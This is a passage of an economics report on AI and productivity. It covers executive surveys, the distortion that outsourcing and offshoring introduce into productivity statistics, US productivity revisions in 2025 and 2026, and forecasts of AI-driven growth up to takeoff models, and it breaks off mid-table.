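| | Perceived, 2025 | Implied, 2025 | Implied, expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and high-skill services | about 2% | about 0.8% | over 2% |
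| Low-skill services, manufacturing and construction | under 1.8% | about 0.4% | under 1.8% |
| All companies | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

For 2026 the executives expected a perceived gain of 3.0 percent, so the gap between the two measures stays at 1.2 points. The averages don't show that the implied gain in 2025 was zero or less at three-quarters of the companies.

Baslandze and colleagues think the implied gains are smaller mainly because revenue takes time to arrive. Staff first have to learn to use the AI, and a better product may not sell more until the following year. In every sector, the perceived gain for 2025 roughly matches the implied gain expected for 2026, which fits a one-year delay. But both numbers come from the same executives in the same survey, so the match shows only that they expect the revenue to come.

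Other explanations are less hopeful. Saved time may not lead to more output. The phone agents' calls got shorter, for example, but they could still answer only the calls that came in. A company may also pass the gain on through lower prices, so that output rises but revenue doesn't. Or the executives may overestimate what AI does, like the developers in METR's first trial, who thought it was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

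All these numbers are rough because executives answered in ranges. An executive who thinks AI helped by 1 percent picks "1 to 5 percent," which the economists count as 3 percent. When they used the bottom or top of each range instead, the gap between perceived and implied gains remained, but the size of both gains changed.

### New products and more customers

AI hardly changed employment in 2025, so nearly all of the implied gain came from revenue. Baslandze and colleagues also compared companies by their reasons for investing in AI. Where developing or improving products was a very important reason, the implied gain was 0.8 points higher than at other companies in 2025, and the gain executives expected for 2026 was 1.2 points higher. The differences were similar for reaching or serving customers better, at 0.8 and 1.1 points. For cutting labor costs, they were only 0.2 and 0.4 points, which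 could be due to chance.

Weighting companies by their number of employees changes the pattern. Cutting labor costs is then associated with a 2.2-point larger expected gain in 2026, while serving customers better has no clear association. Cost-cutting therefore seems to matter more at large companies, where many of the jobs are.

The implied gain also leaves out savings on freelancers and agencies, because these change neither revenue nor staff numbers. As in online retail, some of the extra revenue may be sales taken from competitors.

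### Subtracting purchased services and AI fees

Most companies rent their AI. Baslandze and colleagues report that subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of planned AI spending at companies with fewer than 500 employees and 54 percent at larger ones. Owning more equipment and software accounts for only about 15 percent of the implied productivity gain. In the 1990s, by contrast, companies bought computers and software, and this investment contributed about as much to productivity growth as total factor productivity did.

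Revenue per employee doesn't account for the cost of purchased services, including rented AI. Suppose a company closes its ten-person support team and pays a supplier $700,000 a year to do the same work. It also buys AI subscriptions for $50,000, which so far have changed nothing. If revenue stays the same, revenue per employee rises because the company has ten fewer employees.

| | Before | After | Change |
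|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12,000,000 | $12,000,000 | none |
| Other purchases | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | none |
| Outsourced support | $0 | $700,000 | |
| AI fees | $0 | $50,000 | |
| Employees | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Revenue per employee | $120,000 | $133,333 | +11% |
| Value added per employee | $100,000 | $102,778 | +3% |

If the executive credits AI with the smaller staff, the survey's formula gives an implied gain of 10 percent, even though the AI saved no work. Subtracting the supplier's bill and the AI fees removes most of this false gain. About 3 percent remains because the supplier charges relatively little, as in the earlier help-desk example. Removing the rest would require counting the supplier's hours.

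Outsiders can make the same correction if a company publishes its payroll, since value added equals payroll plus operating profit before depreciation. Baslandze and colleagues use revenue instead of value added, and acknowledge that their estimates may therefore mix real efficiency with changes in purchases and profit margins.

AI fees themselves were too small to matter much at the typical company in the survey. Median planned spending for 2026 was $35,000, less than 0.1 percent of median revenue. The fees may not stay this low. Large companies planned to spend a median of $258 per employee for the whole year, whereas the software company that ordered twice the output was paying $856 per developer per month by April 2026.

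### Two larger surveys

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that more than 90 percent of them said AI had not affected headcount over the past three years, and 89 percent saw no effect on labor productivity.

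*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from about 117,000 American businesses to a Census Bureau survey. Among businesses that used AI, 66 percent used it only to help workers with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

| | Baslandze and colleagues | NBER summary of the four-country survey | Bonney and colleagues |
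|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Nov 2025 to early 2026 |
| Companies with AI | 59% invested in it in 2025 | 69% used it | 18% used it |
| Effect on employment | About zero in 2025 | None at over 90% of firms | A fall at 2% of firms |
| Effect on labor productivity | +0.6% implied, +1.8% perceived in a year | +0.29% over three years | No estimate |

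The surveys all found that few jobs had gone, but their productivity forecasts differ. American executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3 percent over the next three years, while those in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected 3.0 percent in 2026 alone. That gap is large for two groups of American executives answering in the same months, though the wide answer ranges may explain part of it.

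Estimates of the share of companies using AI differ partly because the Census Bureau counts every business equally, and most are small. The American part of the four-country survey gives large employers more weight, and its estimate is 78 percent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Census figure rises only to 32 percent when Bonney and colleagues weight it by employment. The surveys also word their questions differently, and only about 10 percent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted responded.

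These answers are about a year old, and AI adoption was already rising fast when the surveys took place. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent during 2025, as AI News (2026) reports. The Census measure has grown more slowly, staying between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But these shares don't measure how heavily each firm uses AI, and the number of job cuts that American employers attribute to AI more than doubled in 2026.

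Heavier use of AI may have larger effects on jobs. Bonney and colleagues find that companies were more likely to have reduced employment if they used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no clear association with job cuts.

### Listed companies' accounts

Company accounts don't depend on executives' guesses about what AI did. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for statements that the company was using AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it made such statements two quarters in a row. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that hadn't adopted AI.

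Before ChatGPT came out, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the matched companies. Since then it has grown 1.6 points faster, though this could be due to chance. Employment growth has been 0.7 points a year slower, a difference that is statistically clearer.

Rice and Guerrini read this as a sign that AI has begun to replace labor. Outsourcing would look the same in these data, because they don't subtract purchased services from revenue. Profit margins could help tell the two apart, since payments to suppliers reduce profit. Adopters' margins rose by about 2 points, but they were already diverging from other companies' margins before adoption.

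### How much work could have moved?

If sales stay the same, moving 1 percent of staff jobs to contractors raises revenue per employee by about 1 percent. AI barely changed employment in 2025, so such moves probably explain little of that year's 0.6 percent gain.

For 2026, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.9 percent and reduce employment by just under 0.4 percent, or about 502,000 jobs, with both figures weighted to represent the whole economy. Even if every one of those jobs went to a contractor, that would explain only about a fifth of the productivity gain. Work that moves elsewhere could account for more of the gain in finance, where executives expected 1.2 percent fewer jobs and a productivity gain of just over 2 percent. It could also account for up to half of the gain in the four-country survey's forecast for the next three years, which has productivity rising by 1.4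 percent and employment falling by 0.7 percent.

A growing company can also send new work to contractors without cutting any jobs. Its spending on suppliers would then rise, but executives told Baslandze and colleagues that AI had little effect on costs other than labor. That makes large-scale shifting to contractors less likely, though the answer ranges are too coarse to show a change of less than 1 percent. Some work may instead be moving in-house. In the answers about which jobs AI affects, Baslandze and colleagues describe a case where it replaces outsourced accounting and helps the company's own accountants.

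None of the three surveys measures customers' time. If sales and staff numbers have barely changed, customers can't have taken over much of the work employees used to do, but they can still lose time without saving the company any. For example, a company might put a chatbot in front of its support line and still need as many agents, because most callers need an agent even after using the chatbot. The surveys would record no effect on employment or productivity, even though those callers would spend longer getting help. Baslandze and colleagues did ask about customer satisfaction, which executives expected AI to improve, but on Taobao, ratings went up even though just as many customers had to come back.

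### Questions and records that would fill the gap

Baslandze and colleagues already ask companies for their total labor costs and their spending on materials, energy and hired professional services. If the same companies answered again a year later, the economists could calculate the change in value added per employee and check whether companies that credit AI with gains are also buying more services. A few more questions would cover most of what is missing:

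- How did AI change the number of hours that contractors, outsourcing firms and your own staff abroad worked for you?
- How much did you pay for AI, including AI built into other software?
- How long did customers who needed help take to get a solution, counting from their first attempt, and how many had to contact you again about the same problem?

A chief financial officer could probably answer the question about fees, but the head of customer service would know more about the customers.

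Researchers could check some of the answers against government records. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* points to two large databases that the Census Bureau already has, one that tracks employment and payroll at American businesses and one that links workers to their employers. Researchers could combine these with companies' answers about AI to see whether people who leave a company that adopted AI end up together at the same outsourcing firm, and whether that firm grows as its client shrinks. The tax forms that companies file for the freelancers they pay would add those workers to the data. The data would still leave out suppliers' staff abroad and customers' time. The best records of customers' time are the companies' own call and chat logs.

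## US productivity statistics in 2025 and 2026

American output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. This growth is better evidence of saved work than any one company's announcement, because national statistics count the domestic contractors whom most company figures leave out. But offshoring can still distort the national statistics, they exclude customers' time, and the faster growth began before many companies used generative AI.

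### A revision of 1.3 points

On December 8, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour at US nonfarm businesses had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, up from its first estimate of 3.6 percent. An earlier release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, gave the pre-revision growth over four quarters.

| Period | First estimate | Revised |
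|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Yearly average since the end of 2019 | | 2.3% |
| Yearly average, end of 2007 to end of 2019 | | 1.5% |
| Yearly average since 1947 | | 2.2% |

An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it roughly quadruples the quarter's growth and any error in it. Output per hour rose 1.2 percent over the quarter, compared with a first estimate of 0.9 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from output. The government had just raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Mutikani, 2026).

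The 1.3-point revision reflected no change in how much AI companies had used that summer, yet it is larger than the 0.8-point difference between growth since 2019 and growth in the previous business cycle. It is also more than twice the 0.6 percent that executives' answers implied AI had added to productivity in 2025. AI's effect on a single quarter's growth is smaller than the error in the first estimate, so it is hard to detect there.

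Average growth over longer periods is much less sensitive to revisions. The revision changed growth over four quarters by 0.3 percentage points, but it can have changed average annual growth since 2019 by only about 0.05 points. That average, 2.3 percent, is well above the rate of the 2010s but barely above the average since 1947.

The last quarter with productivity growth above 4.9 percent was in 2020, and the cause was layoffs rather than AI. Businesses such as restaurants had let go many people whose output per hour was low, which raised the average for those still at work.

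Measured productivity growth also depends on the sector chosen. Over the past four quarters, output per hour rose 5.0 percent at nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

### Contractors change the industries but not the total

When a company shifts work to a domestic contractor, the hours move from one industry to another. A factory that produces $600,000 of value added in 10,000 hours has a productivity of $60 an hour. If it replaces 1,000 of those hours with workers from a staffing agency, which it pays $30,000, it has $570,000 of value added and 9,000 hours. Its productivity rises 5.6 percent, to $63.33 an hour. The agency adds $30,000 of value added and 1,000 hours, so the two together still produce $60 an hour.

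Agency workers have distorted manufacturing's productivity figures for decades. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2012) estimate in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* that agency workers added 8.2 percent to manufacturing employment in 2000 and 9.2 percent in 2006. Their 2017 update, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, found that official figures understated manufacturing's productivity growth in the recession after 2007, but overstated it in the recovery and over 2007 to 2015 as a whole.

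This error can't explain faster growth in the national total, but it can mislead researchers who compare industries that use a lot of AI with those that use little. An industry that sends more work to contractors will look as if it has become more efficient.

### The price drop that statisticians miss

Offshoring, unlike domestic contracting, can distort the national total, because statisticians often get the price of the imported work wrong.

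A hypothetical economy produces $10 million of goods and services in 100,000 hours. A tenth of those hours go into programming worth $1 million. Companies then buy the same programming abroad for $400,000.

| | Before | After, price drop counted | After, price drop missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sales, at old prices | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Imports, at old prices | $0 | $1.0m | $0.4m |
| Real output | $10.0m | $9.0m | $9.6m |
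| Hours worked in the country | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Output per hour | $100 | $100 | $106.67 |

In the middle column, statisticians recognize that the country is importing as much programming as it used to produce, for 60 percent less. In the last column, they treat the lower spending as a smaller quantity of programming, so productivity seems to rise 6.7 percent although nobody works faster.

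Statisticians can miss the drop because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has separate price indexes for American producers and imports, and neither captures the price change when a buyer switches from a domestic supplier to a foreign one. Houseman (2011), in *Offshoring and Import Price Measurement*, explains that adding new suppliers to the sample sooner wouldn't necessarily help, because the agency would still start from the new supplier's lower price. Her preferred remedy is to survey buyers about what they pay for an input, whoever supplies it.

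Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2011), in *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*, estimated how much this mattered when American factories began to buy many more parts from China and other low-wage countries. They used this approximation:

error in the price index ≈ (1 + measured price growth) × increase in the cheap supplier's share × discount

In 2006, for example, the official price index for farm, construction and mining machinery rose 3.5 percent. Developing countries' share of the supply grew by almost 3.5 percentage points that year, at prices about 40 percent lower. The index therefore overstated the increase by 1.4 points (1.035 × 0.035 × 0.4), and the average price that buyers paid rose 2.1 percent.

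Houseman and colleagues found that official statistics for manufacturing as a whole overstated annual growth in total factor productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points from 1997 to 2007, when measured growth was 1.3 percent a year. The statistics also overstated annual growth in real value added, measured at 3.0 percent, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Outside the computer industry, the error may have accounted for a fifth to a half of growth in real value added.

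The size of the discount is the weak point because cheaper parts may also be lower in quality. Case studies and business reports put the discount for developing countries at 30 to 50 percent. When the economists adjusted import prices for quality, the discount fell to about 25 percent, but the error in total factor productivity stayed near 0.1 points, so the conclusion still holds.

In *Offshoring, Sourcing Substitution Bias and the Measurement of US Import Prices*, Reinsdorf and Yuskavage (2014) estimate that such errors may have accounted for a tenth of the measured growth in total factor productivity for private businesses as a whole over roughly the same years.

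Manufacturing can't explain the recent rise in productivity, because its productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. Offshored services, such as customer support and programming, are a more likely explanation. Houseman warned in 2011 that their rapid growth could cause large errors in the statistics, and that the United States lacked data on the prices of imported services.

At a 60 percent discount, offshoring worth about 0.17 percent of business output a year would add 0.1 points to measured growth. If the offshored jobs are of average productivity, that's about 200,000 jobs a year, which is entirely possible. To produce the whole 0.8-point acceleration since 2019, companies would have had to move about 1.7 million jobs abroad every year while total paid hours in the United States kept growing. Offshoring may well have added a little to recent growth, but it can't have caused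 most of it.

### How much customer time would matter?

Although official figures leave out customers' time, a rough calculation can show how much extra unpaid work would be needed to change the national picture:

extra minutes a week per adult = share of business hours replaced × weekly business hours × 60 ÷ number of adults

About 130 million people work in American businesses outside farming, for an average of 33 hours a week, or about 4.3 billion hours in total. One percent of that is 43 million hours a week. Divided among the roughly 275 million people aged 16 or over in the US, it comes to about nine minutes a week each.

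Nine minutes is only about 3 percent of the 4.5 hours a week that Americans spend on shopping and related travel, by Mandel's count. One call to an airline or a few attempts to get past a chatbot could take that long.

A time-use survey would probably miss nine minutes a week, which is about 80 seconds a day. Suppose 8,000 people each record one day, roughly as in the official American survey, and their shopping time typically differs from the average by 80 minutes. The margin of error is then about 105 seconds for a single year and larger for a change between two years.

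So customers could have taken over 1 percent of business hours without any statistician noticing the time. But for those nine minutes to have raised measured productivity by 1 percent, several other things must also be true:

- Somebody would otherwise have been paid to do the work. An evening spent asking a chatbot about holiday destinations usually replaces nobody.
- A customer's minute replaces a full minute of paid work. If customers take twice as long as trained staff, it takes 18 minutes to replace 1 percent of business hours.
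- Companies actually cut the paid hours, or sell more with the same hours.
- Recorded output doesn't fall, as it would if customers stopped buying the service altogether.

The paid work that firms shift to customers is easier to see than the unpaid work that replaces it. One percent of business hours equals the work of 1.3 million people, and the United States has fewer than three million customer service representatives. To replace that many hours, customers would have to take over almost half of those representatives' work, or a smaller share of it plus much of what cashiers, bank tellers and travel agents do.

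The same calculation rules out work shifted to customers as the main cause of the faster growth since 2019. The extra 0.8 points a year has added up to about 5.4 percent, equivalent to 50 minutes a week for every adult. If shifted work explained all of it, people would be spending almost a fifth more time on shopping and errands than in 2019, and companies would have handed them the work of seven million employees. A change that large would be hard to miss. A contribution of 0.1 points a year would add only about one minute a week per adult each year, and nothing in the statistics contradicts that.

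### Free chatbots and better software

Official statistics can also miss gains from AI, most obviously those from free use. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service, out of an estimated 400 million weekly ChatGPT users. Household consumption in GDP includes nothing for the other users.

Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, estimate what GDP would be if it included free content of every kind, from television to web search and chatbots. They treat free content as barter, in which a chatbot user, for example, gets answers in return for looking at advertising, handing over personal data or being a possible future subscriber. They value the content at what it costs to provide. They then separate household use, which adds to GDP, from business use, which is an input to other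 production. Finally, they divide the value by a price index to get a quantity.

Including free content adds 0.22 percentage points a year to real GDP growth from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022. It also adds 0.18 points a year to productivity growth from 2022 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis summary *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*. The bureau's economists think AI is the likely reason for the increase in free content's contribution to GDP growth. If so, AI accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.22 points, which is the difference between the two periods.

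Most of this depends on the price index. From 2015 to 2025, free content added only 0.03 percentage points a year to GDP growth before adjusting for prices, and 0.15 points after. The index for AI content fell 41 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Half of the index is based on cloud computing prices, and the other half on the finding that the datasets used to train AI doubled in size every eight months. But a chatbot trained on twice as much text doesn't give answers that are twice as useful. Nakamura and colleagues say their estimates are preliminary and rest on strong assumptions about prices.

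On the other hand, their estimate measures production and values a chatbot at its cost. It leaves out the extra benefit to the many people who would pay far more than that to keep it.

For comparison, about two more minutes of unpaid work per adult per week, added every year, would cancel a 0.22-point gain.

The statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Brookings' *Counting AI* gives the example of an AI model that becomes twice as useful through fine-tuning or access to new tools while its recorded cost stays the same. Real output should double, but the usual software price indexes are too coarse to register the change. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Any part of a price rise that reflects a better product should count as more output, not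 inflation.

When statistics miss an improvement in software, the effect on GDP depends on who buys the software. If a household subscribes, GDP omits the improvement. If an accounting firm rents the software and handles more clients as a result, the extra output appears in the accounting industry's figures. The statistics then understate the software industry's productivity and overstate the accounting industry's, but the national total is about right.

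### Reorganization and the J-curve

Companies rarely get much out of a new technology until they have trained people and changed how they work. This takes time and money, and most accounting systems record the spending as an ordinary expense, although it is an investment. As a result, measured productivity first falls below its true level and later grows faster than true productivity, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

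A hypothetical company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year. For one year, five of them do nothing but redesign its work around AI. Sales drop to $9.5 million, so measured output per employee falls 5 percent. If the five had built a new office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output, and measured productivity would not have changed. The next year, all 100 return to their usual jobs, and the new methods make them 5 percent more productive. Measured output per employee rises 10.5 percent, from $95,000 to $105,000, which is more than twice the true improvement.

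Total factor productivity has an additional problem in the later years, when the redesigned organization is a kind of capital that helps produce the output but isn't counted as an input.

In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), the economist Chad Syverson writes that other technologies' J-curves could depress measured productivity for well over a decade, by more than 10 percent in total. He concludes that slow productivity growth wouldn't prove that AI has no effect.

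The J-curve is a convenient excuse because it can explain both slow growth, when companies are still investing, and fast growth, when the investment is paying off. But it does make a prediction that researchers could check with surveys. Unrecorded investment slows measured growth only while its share of working time is rising. It would take half a percentage point off growth every year only if the share of all working hours that companies spend on AI projects rose by 0.5 percentage points each year.

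### Competing explanations for the faster growth

Syverson dates the acceleration to the middle of 2022. Since then, labor productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. AI probably didn't start the acceleration, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. People were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive companies. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible if the faster growth continues.

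A more skeptical explanation is labor hoarding. After the pandemic, many companies kept more staff than they needed because they feared they couldn't hire them back. A company with 100 employees and enough work for 95 can later grow 5 percent without hiring anyone, which gives it a one-time 5 percent rise in output per hour.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues that this accounts for the whole acceleration, according to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Comparing industries, he found that hoarding during the pandemic predicted later productivity gains, while none of six measures of AI use did. He also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. That measure rose only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the start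 of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.5 percent.

The gap between 0.07 and 2.5 percent is large, but total factor productivity also includes measurement errors. Total factor productivity would look too low if companies were at the bottom of a J-curve. The estimate also ends before the third quarter of 2026.

The International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that also attributes the growth to heavier use of equipment and labor and to more investment. Luck, by contrast, finds that growth in capital has slowed. The difference matters for AI because companies have invested heavily in data centers, and more capital per hour can raise output per hour before AI saves anyone any work.

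In an analysis mostly finished in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small and that the acceleration probably has older causes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in March Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, though it found gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses.

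Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on economics, is somewhat more positive. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports his estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That would be less than a tenth of the 5.4 percent by which productivity now exceeds the level it would have reached at the old growth rate. Furman says that most companies are not yet using AI seriously, that some have become less productive while they learn how, and that perhaps a tenth already have large gains.

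These views differ less than they seem to, since all of them are compatible with AI having played no part in 2022 and adding a few tenths of a point a year by 2026. They are harder to reconcile with the executives' expectation that AI would raise productivity by 1.9 percent in 2026 alone. If AI had done that, everything else would have contributed only about 0.5 percent to productivity growth over the last four quarters, a third of the rate of the 2010s.

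### Industries that use the most AI

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest where companies use it most. Syverson tested this by comparing each sector's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked.

Productivity accelerated more in sectors that use more AI, but with so few sectors the pattern could easily be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which uses little AI but accelerated a lot. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against leaving out a sector just because it doesn't fit.

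In retail, work also moves easily between staff and customers. Self-checkout shifts the cashier's work to the customer, while home delivery shifts the customer's shopping trip to paid pickers and drivers. Measured retail productivity depends on which shift grows faster, and Syverson's data can't separate either one from a real improvement.

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* also finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs. The result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI use became widespread. This is a serious weakness because the timing is what distinguishes the effect of AI from that of the pandemic's end.

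The largest figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. Growth in the sector has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest rise is about six percentage points above average.

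Information companies employ 1.8 percent of American workers, but their output per worker is about four times the national average. By the FRED Blog's figures, the sector makes up roughly 7 percent of real output, so six extra percentage points of growth in the sector add about 0.4 points to the national rate.

Some of it probably comes from selling AI. As Carollo and colleagues note, companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. When a law firm subscribes to an AI service, the information sector's output rises by the subscription price. Any time the lawyers save would appear in the figures for legal services.

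Greater use of contractors could also explain part of the growth, since the calculation divides output by the sector's own employees only. Subtracting the sector's payments to contractors from its output offsets little of this effect. Value added per information worker is about $585,000 a year, so if a contractor replaces an employee for $100,000, most of that value added remains in the sector's total. Moving 1 percent of jobs to contractors in other sectors would raise measured output per worker by about 0.8 percent.

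Information companies would have had to move about 6 percent of their jobs, or some 180,000, to contractors in a single year to produce all six extra points. That seems too many, but moving a third of that number would account for two of the six points. Checking whether this happened would require knowing how many hours contractors in the United States and abroad work for information companies, and the published figures for the sector don't include those hours.

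## What firm evidence implies for forecasts of very fast growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to an economy that doubles every year. The lower forecasts mostly add up task-level gains like those of the support agents and programmers. These sums can be somewhat too high if they count work that was only shifted to other people. The highest forecasts are of takeoff, meaning growth many times the historical rate, and are based on AI replacing human labor across the economy and in research. Takeoff depends on whether production still needs people at all, whoever employs them.

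### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists add up task-level gains with Hulten's theorem (1978), multiplying the cost saving on each task by the task's share of total spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 1 percent of the economy and becomes 20 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.2 percent. This frees bookkeepers and computers to produce something else, which in a competitive economy is worth about as much as they cost. The approximation becomes less accurate as the savings get larger.

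Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, he assumed that AI can affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. AI saves 27 percent of labor costs on these tasks, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent.

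4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent, about ten times as much, because they chose a higher value for every input. The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time. The last column assumes that a third of the saving is work shifted to people the original estimates left out.

| | Gain over ten years | If a third of the saving is shifted work |
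|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.44% |
| Labor cost saving of 40% instead of 27% | 0.98% | 0.66% |
| 50% of exposed tasks profitable instead of 23% | 1.4% | 0.96% |
| 60% of GDP exposed instead of 20% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| All of Aghion and Bunel's inputs | 6.8% | 4.6% |

Raising the average saving from 27 to 40 percent would cancel the one-third correction for shifted work, and wider adoption would outweigh it several times over. One third is also a pessimistic guess for the better experiments, since both customers and agents saved time at the software company.

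The correction to GDP depends on who takes over the work. If domestic contractors do, their wages are still a cost, and Acemoglu's estimate falls to 0.44 percent. If customers do the work and pay the same price as before, GDP can still rise by the full 0.66 percent, but customers lose free time, which GDP doesn't count.

### Newer estimates

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar calculation for three scenarios up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

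| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when AI does a task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

GDP rises more than total factor productivity because automated tasks need more computers and other capital, which also add to output. Korinek and colleagues place the OECD's estimates near the modest scenario. Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year is near the substantial scenario, as is a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply a GDP gain of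 about 8 percent.

All three scenarios start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it about one in every ten times they did those tasks. AI was therefore involved in only 1.4 percent of all work. At the substantial scenario's starting gain per task, this would have raised total factor productivity by about 0.3 percent so far. By 2030, the share of all work involving AI reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one.

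Forecasts of very fast growth therefore depend far more on adoption than on shifted work. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so adoption has plenty of room to grow.

### The feedback loop behind takeoff

American growth has averaged roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects predictions of much faster growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" mentions 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

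Adding machines without adding workers normally brings smaller and smaller gains. For example, a second computer doesn't help an accountant much. But if AI can do the accountant's job, a company can buy AI to do the extra work as well as the extra computers, and doubling its capital can double its output.

The research group Epoch AI built a model of this process, described in *GATE* (2025). It works as a loop:

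1. The economy invests part of its output in chips, data centers and AI research.
2. This increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
3. With more effective compute, AI can do more kinds of tasks and supply more "digital workers" for each one.
4. Output rises, which leaves more to invest in AI.

A simplified calculation illustrates how this can speed up growth. In a fully automated economy,

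growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

If the economy invests 20 percent of its output, produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, it grows 3 percent a year. Growth rises to 11 percent if its machines become twice as productive, and to 27 percent if they become four times as productive. In this example, full automation produces takeoff only if the machines also keep improving.

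Research closes a second loop, because AI that helps with research can improve the machines, which then automate more work, including more research.

The GATE model includes several factors that slow these loops, such as data center construction time, limits on energy, and fixed resources like land. It leaves out others. For example, it measures AI inputs by effective compute and ignores shortages of training data. It also uses a fixed list of tasks, so it omits new tasks that might need people. Users choose many of the assumptions, so the model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting a date.

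### Weak links

Both loops slow down if some essential tasks still need people. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost:

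output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. The lower σ is, the more the remaining tasks limit output.

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
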